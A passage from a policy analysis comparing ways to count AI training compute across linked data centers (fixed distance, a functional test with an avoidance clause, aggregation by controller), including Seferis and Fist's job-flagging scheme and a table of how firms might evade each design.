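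A functional test describes the concern more accurately, and the avoidance clause covers arrangements that the definition misses. It lets the regulator disregard a layout whose main purpose is to stay below a threshold. Air law already has narrow versions of this clause. The law firm Clark Hill describes an EPA rule that creates a category for temporary turbines used for less than 24 months and forbids companies to replace one temporary turbine with another to get around permitting. The MIRI draft's ban on breaking up sets of chips is similar.

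The clause has to allow legitimate ways of staying small, such as the enforceable emission limits that Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* describes. A plant that accepts such a limit gives up the right to emit more, while a company that moves half its chips to another town and still trains on all of them has accepted no comparable limit. A compute rule could distinguish the two based on whether the company can still use the chips together. This test would also avoid most arguments about motive, which companies would usually win by showing that the second town had spare electricity.

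Adding up everything under one controller removes the question of which sites are linked. The operator of the four sites in the worked example would report 160,000 H100-equivalents whatever its cables or current jobs. Seferis and Fist propose a version in which the controller is the cloud customer:

1. Each provider checks a job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines. A job that exceeds any of the three limits is potentially training.
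2. The system adds up one customer's potential training jobs that run one after another.
3. It also adds up jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data.
4. It flags the customer for inspection if the combined operations or the combined speed pass a limit.

They suggest flagging single jobs at 10²⁴ FLOP when the legal threshold is 10²⁶, so a customer would have to split a run at the legal threshold into more than 100 pieces to keep each one below the flagging limit. They would also set a speed limit so low that training a frontier model would take at least three or four years. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that speed limit is roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s.

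This method depends on providers recognizing that two accounts belong to one customer, so it needs a strict rule on subsidiaries. It also identifies parallel jobs by the large amounts of data they exchange. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that it would fail if separate jobs could train one model with almost no communication, but they doubted this would work at scale because the experiments they cite used only four servers with eight chips each. Google's run across four regions has since weakened that argument. At 2 Gbit/s, the lowest speed in that run, a link carries about 22 terabytes a day. A provider could notice that much traffic but might mistake it for routine copying.

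| Design | What the regulator needs to know | Simplest way around it | Whom it covers without good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | Locations and owners | Build just beyond the limit | Neighboring data centers with no fast link between them |
| Functional test with an avoidance clause | Which sites worked on which model, or could have | Conceal the joint run | Few, if the rule defines the link narrowly |
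| Everything under one controller | Owners, parent companies and large rental contracts | Divide the chips among companies that look unrelated | Clouds with many small, separate sites |

How much the last column matters depends on the duty. A cloud company with 4,000 chips in each of 40 cities loses little by filing one annual report on all of them. It would have good reason to object if the same count made it guard every site as though a frontier model were stored there. Counting by controller therefore suits a reporting duty, and the functional test suits heavier duties that should fall only on sites working together. Applying the tests in that order would also help with the evidence, because the regulator could use the reports to choose which few companies' records to examine.

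All three designs bind firms, which a government can inspect and fine, but they would not expose a government that hid its own data centers. To detect that, Scher and colleagues rely on chip tracking, intelligence agencies and inspections on demand.
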